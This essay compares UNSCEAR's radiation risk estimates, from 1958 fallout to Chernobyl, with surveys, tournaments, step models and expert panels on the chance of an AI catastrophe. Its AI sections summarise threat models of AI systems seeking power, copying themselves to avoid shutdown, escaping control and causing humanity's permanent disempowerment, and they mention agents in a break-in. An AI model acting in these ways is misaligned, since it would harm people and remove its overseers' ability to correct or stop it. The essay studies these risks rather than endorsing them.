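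The experts had a reason for leaving the number out, and its absence should not be read as a zero. If harm is proportional to dose, each year of testing causes a fixed number of cases, regardless of people's other exposure. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, a year of testing might harm nobody, or it might push people over the threshold who were already close to it because of X-rays, natural radiation and earlier tests. In that case, nobody can say how many people a year's tests will harm without first adding up all their other exposure.

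Nobody disputed the model for genetic damage, which assumed no threshold, but the experts' estimates of serious cases from a year of tests still ranged from 1,140 to 45,600. This 40-fold range came from two uncertain inputs. The experts could only place the dose that doubles the natural mutation rate between 0.1 and 1 Sv, a factor of 10, and the share of births already affected by mutations between 1% and 4%, a factor of 4.

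The experts refused to attach a likelihood to their figures. They wrote that these were not the expected result or even the likely one, but "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge". They are honest conditional estimates, because a reader can see which assumption produces which result and redo the calculation with a different one. But the reader cannot tell whether the committee's members thought the two assumptions equally plausible or nearly all favoured one.

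Politicians and their advisers then used the version of the estimate that suited them. In the December debate, the Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin told the Assembly that continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. The record of his speech has no range and no mention of a threshold, so he presented a conditional figure as a forecast. A few years later, a witness in the US congressional hearings *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* estimated that 120 million survivors of a nuclear war would develop at most 12,000 cases of leukaemia over 30 to 40 years. The witness treated the proportional model as an upper limit, "as was done" in the 1958 report. But the committee had warned of errors in both directions. *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, an N.Z. Press Association account from the day after the report came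 out, quotes the committee as urging great caution "in view of a possible underestimation", and also as allowing that its estimate might exaggerate the hazard.

American diplomats had anticipated the first of these. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, sent in May 1958, Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, listed passages in the draft that other countries or the press might quote without their qualifications. One passage gave a tentative worst-case range of 2,000 to 30,000 leukaemia cases a year from continued tests, along with 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours. The same draft showed that tests were a small hazard next to medical and natural radiation, but Lodge did not expect this to help much.

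### The vote on testing

The members found it harder to agree on one paragraph of conclusions than on the estimates. The Soviet Union wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but the committee rejected this by 10 votes to 3. Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria, voted with the Soviet Union, while India and Belgium abstained.

The paragraph that the majority adopted is less direct. It states that all steps to reduce people's exposure "will act to the benefit of human health", including avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine and industry and ending the contamination from nuclear explosions. It adds that controlling these sources involves national and international decisions outside the scope of the committee's work. Readers who wanted the tests stopped and governments that wanted to continue them could each quote part of this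 paragraph.

Lodge's telegram refers to a Belgian draft of this paragraph, which the State Department considered the best it could get in the committee. Lodge warned that people would still read it as a call to suspend the tests. He also advised that if Washington was moving towards a suspension anyway, it should announce the change before the report appeared. Officials in at least one capital were therefore weighing the sentence's political effect a month before the scientists adopted it, although the final wording was not what those officials would have liked.

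India separately proposed that the committee declare that nuclear tests were at present the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. The vote was five in favour, five against and five abstentions, according to the N.Z. Press Association, which reported how each country voted.

| Vote on the Indian proposal | Countries |
|---|---|
| For | Brazil, France, India, Japan, United States |
| Against | Argentina, Australia, Britain, Mexico, Sweden |
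| Abstained | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |

The votes did not follow Cold War blocs. The United States voted for a statement that blamed the tests, and the Soviet Union, which had just asked for a ban, abstained.

After the votes, the committee unanimously adopted the whole report and recorded both failed proposals in footnotes. Sweden's delegate told the Assembly that the disagreement over the paragraph had mainly concerned the committee's terms of reference and did not affect its unanimity on the science. That fairly describes the dispute over the Soviet proposal, which would have had a scientific body make a recommendation. It is less accurate for the Indian proposal, because the committee split three ways on whether tests were the main cause of rising contamination, a factual question of the kind the Assembly had set it up to answer.

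Unanimity on the science was also easier to reach than it sounds, because the report estimated the consequences both with and without a threshold, so scientists who held either view could sign it. That is an argument for the method, since the report came out on time and showed the disagreement openly. It also makes the unanimous vote weak evidence of how much the members agreed.

Sweden's delegate also said that, barely six months after the committee had finished, new research had already cast doubt on whether effects were proportional to dose at very small doses. If the doubt held up, he said, the long-term effect of small amounts of strontium and caesium might be negligible. Had the committee endorsed a single model, its report would have needed correcting before the Assembly discussed it.

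### One risk figure instead of two assumptions

From 1972 the committee published numerical estimates of cancer risk, drawn mainly from the atomic-bomb survivors. The estimates gradually turned into a single figure.

In its 1994 report, UNSCEAR set out how it got there. Survivor data up to 1987 implied that a dose of 1 Sv gives a person an 11% lifetime risk of dying from a solid cancer and a 1% risk of dying from leukaemia. Most survivors were still alive, so these percentages depended on a projection. If the added risk fades with time, as some studies suggested, the solid-cancer figure drops by 20% to 40%. The committee then divided by two to get from high doses to low ones:

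(11% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 6% per sievert

Projections in which the risk faded gave results as low as about 4%. The committee concluded that a "nominal value" of 5%, which followed from its 1988 report, still seemed valid.

A regulator can do much more with 5% per sievert than with two columns, one of which has no number in it. A hospital can compare the risk from a scan with the disease it might find, and an engineer can decide whether more shielding is worth its cost. But "4% to 6%" looks like the full extent of the uncertainty, when it covers only different ways of projecting the survivors' risk into old age. It leaves out the possibility of a threshold, which was one of the two cases in the 1958 leukaemia calculation. The division by two is also a judgment. People who relied on the ICRP's 1977 nominal value for fatal cancer, 1.25% per sievert, would not have expected it to quadruple, but it had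 reached 5% by 1990, after longer follow-up of the survivors and new estimates of their doses.

The committee acknowledged the weak point in the same report. It wrote that epidemiological studies cannot detect or quantify significant effects at low doses, and that comparisons of areas with high and low natural radiation in six countries had found no statistically significant association with cancer. But people who repeat a percentage from a report usually leave out the paragraph that qualifies it.

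The 1994 report also dealt with the strongest challenge to the 5%, the argument that a small dose prepares cells to repair later damage. The committee devoted one of the report's two annexes to this idea, called the adaptive response, and the other to the epidemiology of radiation and cancer, according to the IAEA's *Biological effects of low doses of ionizing radiation* (1994).

UNSCEAR assessed each step of the argument separately. It found substantial evidence that a small conditioning dose reduces the number of mutations and broken chromosomes when cells later receive a bigger one, though the effect appeared only under particular conditions and not in every type of cell. Extensive animal data and limited human data did not support the next step, that this response lowers the number of cancers. The committee therefore called it premature to draw conclusions for radiation protection. It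 said further research would have to establish how the extra repair compares with the damage that remains.

This is probably the best piece of reporting in the committee's record. Supporters of the adaptive response could find their evidence stated fairly and see exactly where the majority began to disagree with them. The French academies later weighed similar evidence differently, and a reader of both documents can tell where the academies and the committee disagree.

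### The Chernobyl death toll

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In its 2008 report, UNSCEAR counted the harm it could identify. Of the plant staff and emergency workers, 134 had suffered acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them had died within months. Doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who were children or teenagers in 1986, a large share of them due to radioactive iodine in milk. By 2005, 15 of these cancers had been fatal.

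The committee declined to use models to project the number of deaths among the millions of people who had received low doses, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

Other people had already published projections. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN bodies and the three most affected countries, announced that up to 4,000 people might eventually die from the radiation. UNSCEAR was a member of the Forum. That figure covered only the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposures. In 2006 the WHO added some 5 million residents of other contaminated areas and arrived at about 9,000 deaths. Elisabeth Cardis, an epidemiologist then at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and her colleagues estimated the toll for the whole of Europe. Two British scientists, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, estimated it for the world at the request of a Green member of the European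 Parliament. The highest of these estimates came from the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors, who put the toll at 985,000 by 2004.

| Projection | Whom it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum (2005) | the 600,000 most exposed | up to 4,000 |
| WHO (2006) | the same people and about 5 million others nearby | about 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues (2006) | about 570 million Europeans, to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
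| Fairlie and Sumner (2006) | the world | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Yablokov and co-authors (2009) | the world, to 2004, all causes | 985,000 |

The first four figures mostly answer different questions, though newspapers presented them all as rival answers. All four assume that small doses carry proportionally small risks, and the totals grow mainly because each covers more people. Yablokov's figure instead comes from comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributing the difference to radiation. That method also picks up the effects of poverty, alcohol and the collapse of the Soviet health system, so the figure deserves little weight.

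UNSCEAR could have produced a number in one line. Its 1988 report had put the worldwide collective dose from the accident at about 600,000 person-sieverts, and its nominal risk was 5% per sievert:

600,000 person-Sv × 5% = 30,000 deaths

Fairlie and Sumner's lower figure is this product. The committee had published both factors and would not multiply them.

There is a good case for the refusal. Cardis and colleagues expected several hundred million cancers from other causes among the same Europeans over the same decades. Against that total, no study could detect 16,000 deaths from the accident or rule them out. If UNSCEAR had printed the number, people would have repeated it as a body count, as they did with the Forum's 4,000, which was often reported as the toll of the whole accident.

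But a reader of the 2008 report learns of a few dozen deaths of identified people and gets no idea whether the rest might number zero, thousands or tens of thousands. The committee could have followed its own example from 1958 and written "about 30,000 if risk is proportional to dose all the way down, and possibly none if there is a threshold above these doses". That range is wide, but journalists could have compared it with the figure of 985,000. Instead, anyone who wanted a total had to get it from another body or a campaigner.

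### Attributing effects and inferring risks

The General Assembly had asked UNSCEAR in 2007 to clarify how it judges harm from low doses of radiation in large populations. In its 2012 report, UNSCEAR drew a distinction that gave the Chernobyl decision a general basis.

Attribution means determining whether radiation caused an effect that has already been observed. A doctor can often be sure that radiation caused a patient's burn, but not that it caused a tumour. Epidemiologists can still attribute an excess of cancers in a population to radiation if the excess is large enough to distinguish from chance and other causes. The excess of thyroid cancers after Chernobyl was large enough, although no single patient can know whether radiation caused their cancer.

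Inference uses a model to estimate the risk from a dose, either to predict future effects or to estimate effects nobody can observe. The result is conditional on the model, and no study need ever confirm it. In the earlier example of 100,000 people who each receive 10 mSv, a scientist can use the linear model to infer 50 deaths but could never attribute any of them to the radiation.

The committee therefore advised against estimating deaths by multiplying very low doses, no higher than natural background, by large populations. It recognised that health authorities sometimes need such estimates to compare options or allocate resources, and said they should then apply the method consistently, state the uncertainties and treat the resulting deaths as "notional".

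The distinction clears up a real confusion. "Nobody has shown any deaths" and "the model implies 50 deaths" can both be true, but people on both sides of the nuclear debate had been using one to refute the other. The rule is more debatable. The 1958 leukaemia estimates were based on multiplying a marrow dose of 0.12 mSv by 3 billion people, which the committee now advises against. But governments needed to know that a practice trivial for each individual might not be trivial for the world, and they learned this from that calculation.

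The committee's wording is also easy for outsiders to misread. In its 2013 report on the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, UNSCEAR expected no "discernible" increase in most cancers. It meant that any increase would probably be too small for studies to detect, and it said this did not rule out some extra cases. To most readers, "no discernible increase" means "no increase". When the committee gave its first findings that May, IPS's *U.N. Downplays Health Effects of Nuclear Radiation* (2013) reported that doctors and civil society groups were accusing UN bodies of making inaccurate statements about lingering radioactivity.

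An AI panel would face the distinction between attributing harm and inferring risk sooner than UNSCEAR did. It can attribute harm from past incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but every estimate of extreme AI risk is an inference because no such catastrophe has occurred. The inference usually comes from a model supported by far less evidence than the linear one. A panel that followed the 2012 rule strictly could not report on the outcomes that worry people most, but the labels are still worth copying.

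UNSCEAR returned to the choice of model in its 2020/2021 report, in an annex on the biological mechanisms behind cancer at low doses. It found good justification for continuing to infer risks from a model without a threshold, because mutations and chromosome damage play a well-established part in cancer and even low doses cause them. It also discussed mechanisms that could make the relation between dose and risk depart from a straight line, such as effects on the immune system and on neighbouring cells, but judged that they were not yet understood well enough to change the practice. The committee, which left the question open in 1958, now supports a model without a threshold as a basis for inference, without claiming that the true relation is a straight line.

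### The charge of closeness to nuclear states

Critics have long said that UNSCEAR plays down harm because the states that appoint its members have nuclear weapons and reactors to defend. NIRS, a US group that campaigns against nuclear power, has published a piece attacking the "minimalist reporting" of the IAEA and UNSCEAR after Chernobyl. The piece objects to an official count of 32 deaths, 200 heavily exposed people and 2,000 thyroid cancers, and to treating death from cancer as the only harm worth counting.

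Historians make a broader version of the argument. Lindee and colleagues write that geopolitical and industrial agendas have shaped the procedures for judging radiation risk, "usually with limited or no input from those exposed". They quote Hans Blix, who in 2006 praised UNSCEAR's first fifty years, calling its reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific" and crediting them with large reductions in exposure worldwide. The historians consider this hyperbolic, and Blix was hardly a neutral witness, having run the IAEA for sixteen years. Their sharpest criticism, however, is of the IAEA, which regulates and promotes nuclear energy as well as assessing its risks.

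The committee's record is better evidence than his praise. The 1958 report alarmed the American ambassador, which it would not have done if the committee's members had been working for the nuclear powers. In 1994 the committee declined to endorse the adaptive response, although doing so would have suited every reactor operator. Its nominal risk estimate is also close to that of BEIR VII, whose committee did not report to the UN. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because both committees rely on data from the same survivors and draw on a small pool of specialists.

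The charge has more force when it concerns what the committee chooses to report. Each estimate it has published is defensible, but since 2008 it has held that it need not estimate deaths that nobody can attribute to radiation, which happens to spare governments and operators the largest numbers. This can happen without bad faith, because delegates who must all accept a text will find it easier to agree to leave a number out than to agree on which number to print.

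It also matters who had seats on the committee. Bravo's fallout hit the people of Rongelap and other Marshall Islands, who had no delegation because the United States then administered the islands. It also hit the crew of a fishing boat from Japan, which did have a seat in 1958. Japan voted against the Soviet call for an end to testing and voted for the Indian statement that the tests were to blame.

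## Where estimates of extreme AI risk come from and why they differ

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are inferences. Most come from expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from experts when data do not settle the question. Researchers have surveyed people who work on AI, run forecasting tournaments, and had sceptics argue for weeks with people who are worried about AI risk. A few writers have listed the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and multiplied the probabilities of those steps.

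Estimates of extreme AI risk cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Single opinions like these get the most attention. A September 2026 CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives one insider's estimate without a time period, so a panel could do little with it.

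### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It reached about 18,500 working addresses, offered most people $50, and received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw one of three questions, assigned at random, about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

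| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The often-cited mean of "about 14%" is for the last wording only. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

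In the second row, people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher answers, on average, than people asked about AI causing extinction by any route. This is inconsistent, because the first outcome is one case of the second and cannot be more likely. The gap between the two means is more than two and a half standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

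Another question drew lower answers. It asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Consistent respondents should have given a number higher than the 16.2% in the table, because this category is at least as broad as extinction and the question assumed that very capable AI would arrive.

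Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. It also found the same median of 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

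That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the subject. If the median stays the same when everyone who has thought harder about it is left out, it can hardly be the product of careful analysis. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the true median is 3% or 8%.

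The 2023 figures are also getting old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not yet published it when it wrote the *FAQ*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose a slower one. The questions differ, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

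### The 2022 tournament

A tournament gives people reasons to be accurate and time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts on particular threats and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in stages and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

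The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert at about 3%. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90% of participants ranging from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the seven who answered exactly zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

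Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. The organisers hoped that short-term questions would show whose judgment to trust, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
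|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. This is a weak reason to trust the experts' 3% estimate over the superforecasters' 0.4%, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters did worse than a rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their long-term risk estimates and found correlations close to zero. So far, accuracy on questions that resolve in three years is almost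 no help in judging which view of extinction is right, though more questions resolve in 2030.

The Olympiad result is evidence about speed, too, and a person can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the same institute tried to find out why the two camps disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

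They forecast an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, strictly defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The worried participants' estimates fell only slightly, and the sceptics caused little of that fall. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

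The two groups disagree about how often powerful AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everybody would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. Both thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median chance they gave that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, because members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well.

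Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. They illustrate the arithmetic with a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign appears. If it appears, the sceptic moves to 3.37%, and if it does not, to 0.41%. The two possibilities have to average out to the starting estimate:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

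One of the best cruxes the 22 participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, they expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

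The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Several sceptics objected to that label because they considered a 1% risk high.

The study is small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed. The researchers found the worried experts through the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The results are good evidence about how the two camps differ, but they do not show how many AI experts belong to each.

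### Multiplying the steps

In a step model, an estimate's author has to show the reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known one in 2021. It concerns AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and it gives the probability that each step will happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents that plan becomes feasible | 65% |
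| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised the total from 5% to more than 10%.

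Readers can see which step they disagree with, which they can't do with a survey median. But small differences at each step multiply into a large difference in the total. Someone slightly more pessimistic at every step might choose 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 98%, which gives a total of about 20%. Someone slightly more optimistic might choose 50%, 70%, 25%, 50%, 25% and 90%, which gives about 1%. All of these probabilities are within 20 percentage points of the original estimates, and few people could defend choosing 40% over 25% for the third step, yet the two totals differ by a factor of 20.

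The method also goes wrong if people forget that a step is conditional. The fifth step is the probability of a takeover in a world where AI systems are already seeking power and doing great damage, and someone who pictures today's world will underestimate it. The model covers only one route to catastrophe, so even a correct product would be a minimum for the total risk. It leaves out terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, for example.

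*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates well-known positions by assigning probabilities to four steps. The row labelled with LeCun's name sets the first step at 0.5 and each of the others at 0.01, for a risk of about 0.01% or less. The paper warns that these inputs are its own illustrations and should not be attributed to the people named. The warning is necessary because a row of decimals looks like a derivation even when an author chose the inputs to match a known opinion.

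### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates conditional on two scenarios, a slow one in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

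| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

To get an overall risk, a reader still has to decide how likely each scenario is. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two. A minister who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6% by 2100. A colleague who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%. Their results differ by more than a factor of two, even though both accept the experts' risk estimate for each scenario.

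LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than the experts were, so their higher estimate here suggests that they are more skeptical that accidents would escalate into catastrophe than that accidents would happen.

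A second large exercise produced much higher figures for "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 types of AI risk. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at an average of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, it was still above 10% for five.

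LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%. Most of the difference between this estimate and the Delphi study's comes from the meaning of "catastrophe". In the Delphi study, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (a threshold Hurricane Katrina exceeded), or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

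The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk frameworks. That may be true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but the study did not estimate the chance of that outcome separately from the other harms.

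### Why the numbers differ

Set side by side, the main results look like a violent quarrel, but no two rows answer the same question.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | superforecasters; AI experts | extinction | by 2100 | 0.4%; 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | sceptics; worried experts | extinction or near-permanent collapse | by 2100 | 0.12%; 20% |
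| Grace and colleagues | published AI researchers | extinction or permanent disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | mixed experts | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2% if slow; 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk experts | a million deaths, $100 billion or similar | by late 2030 | 21.5% for one risk |

The estimates are medians except in the last row, which gives a mean.

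**Outcome and period.** "Disempowerment", unlike extinction, includes worlds in which everyone is alive and AI systems run things. In the debate study, the gap between the two camps depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. Under the strict definition, the worried group's median was about 170 times the sceptics'. When asked about the chance of more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the worried group 32%, a ratio of 32.

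**Wording.** Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower answers. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but wording affected their answers too. In the 2023 survey, those who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same point 34 years away.

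People who report survey answers sometimes misinterpret the question's wording. In an early LEAP wave, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed each scenario, and at first published the average answer as the probability of that scenario. If every expert were certain that a quarter of the panel would say "rapid", the published probability would be 25%, even though they would all put the chance of a majority for "rapid" at zero. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

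Estimates depend partly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the first question in the table of researchers' answers. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so it was not a random sample. The Harvard question also specified "unimpeded" AI and offered ranges instead of a blank box. Expert samples can be self-selected too. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only gathering on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Many of them had chosen careers working on this risk, presumably because they already thought it was large.

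**Starting assumptions.** The sceptics in the 2023 debate started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim about something as abrupt as extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and neither side could show that its own was the right starting point. Field finds a similar split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and experts who see it as an agent that may escape control. He also finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that part of the disagreement correlates with this exposure. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

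The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI systems doing dangerous things. The worried group thought the theory already justified concern, but would have become somewhat less worried if years had passed without dangerous abilities appearing. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in is therefore more informative to the sceptics than to the worried group. But the sceptics can accept that the agents did it and still deny that a stronger system would do the same on a larger scale, or that companies would let it.

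### What changed people's minds

Argument changed risk estimates very little, both in the four-month tournament and in the eight-week debate. News about AI had more effect, but mostly on how fast people expected AI to progress. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, and the forecast date for an even chance that machines can outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, or 10% when the question was worded in terms of losing control, and the mean estimate for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, as LEAP's experts believe, a 13-year shift should have raised the risk estimates at least somewhat.

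Superforecasters have recently almost caught up with experts in how much impact they expect AI to have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. However, the scale measures importance, so a higher forecast does not necessarily imply a higher estimate of the risk that AI will kill people.

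In the 2023 debate, one of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Being influenced by peers is reasonable if they notice evidence one has missed, but it also means that 40 estimates from people who read and trust one another contain much less information than 40 independent estimates.

### How far the comparison with radiation goes

Radiation scientists and AI forecasters both extrapolate from observed cases to unobserved ones, and some have made similar arguments. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. This assumes that society's defences can cope with damage below some threshold, much as the French academies thought cells could.

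The comparison is weaker for dose, the horizontal axis of the graph. A nuclear worker's badge records a dose in millisieverts, but AI has no agreed unit of exposure. Computing power and the number of AI agents in use are candidates. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, close to what LEAP's experts had expected for the end of the year. But this measures ability rather than exposure, so a model would get the same score whether it was confined to a laboratory or running freely on the internet. The slow and rapid scenarios are the closest equivalent to two doses, and LEAP's 2% and 10% are the closest to two points on a dose-response curve, although both points are opinions rather than measurements.

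Radiation scientists also extrapolate in the easier direction. They know roughly how much harm 1 Sv does and that zero dose does none, so they are arguing about the doses in between. AI forecasters must extrapolate from small incidents to an outcome far beyond anything on record, with no data at that extreme to constrain their estimates.

They also have nothing comparable to the 120,321 people in the survivor study. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk had been as high as 5% a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for four years would have been 0.95⁴, or 81%.

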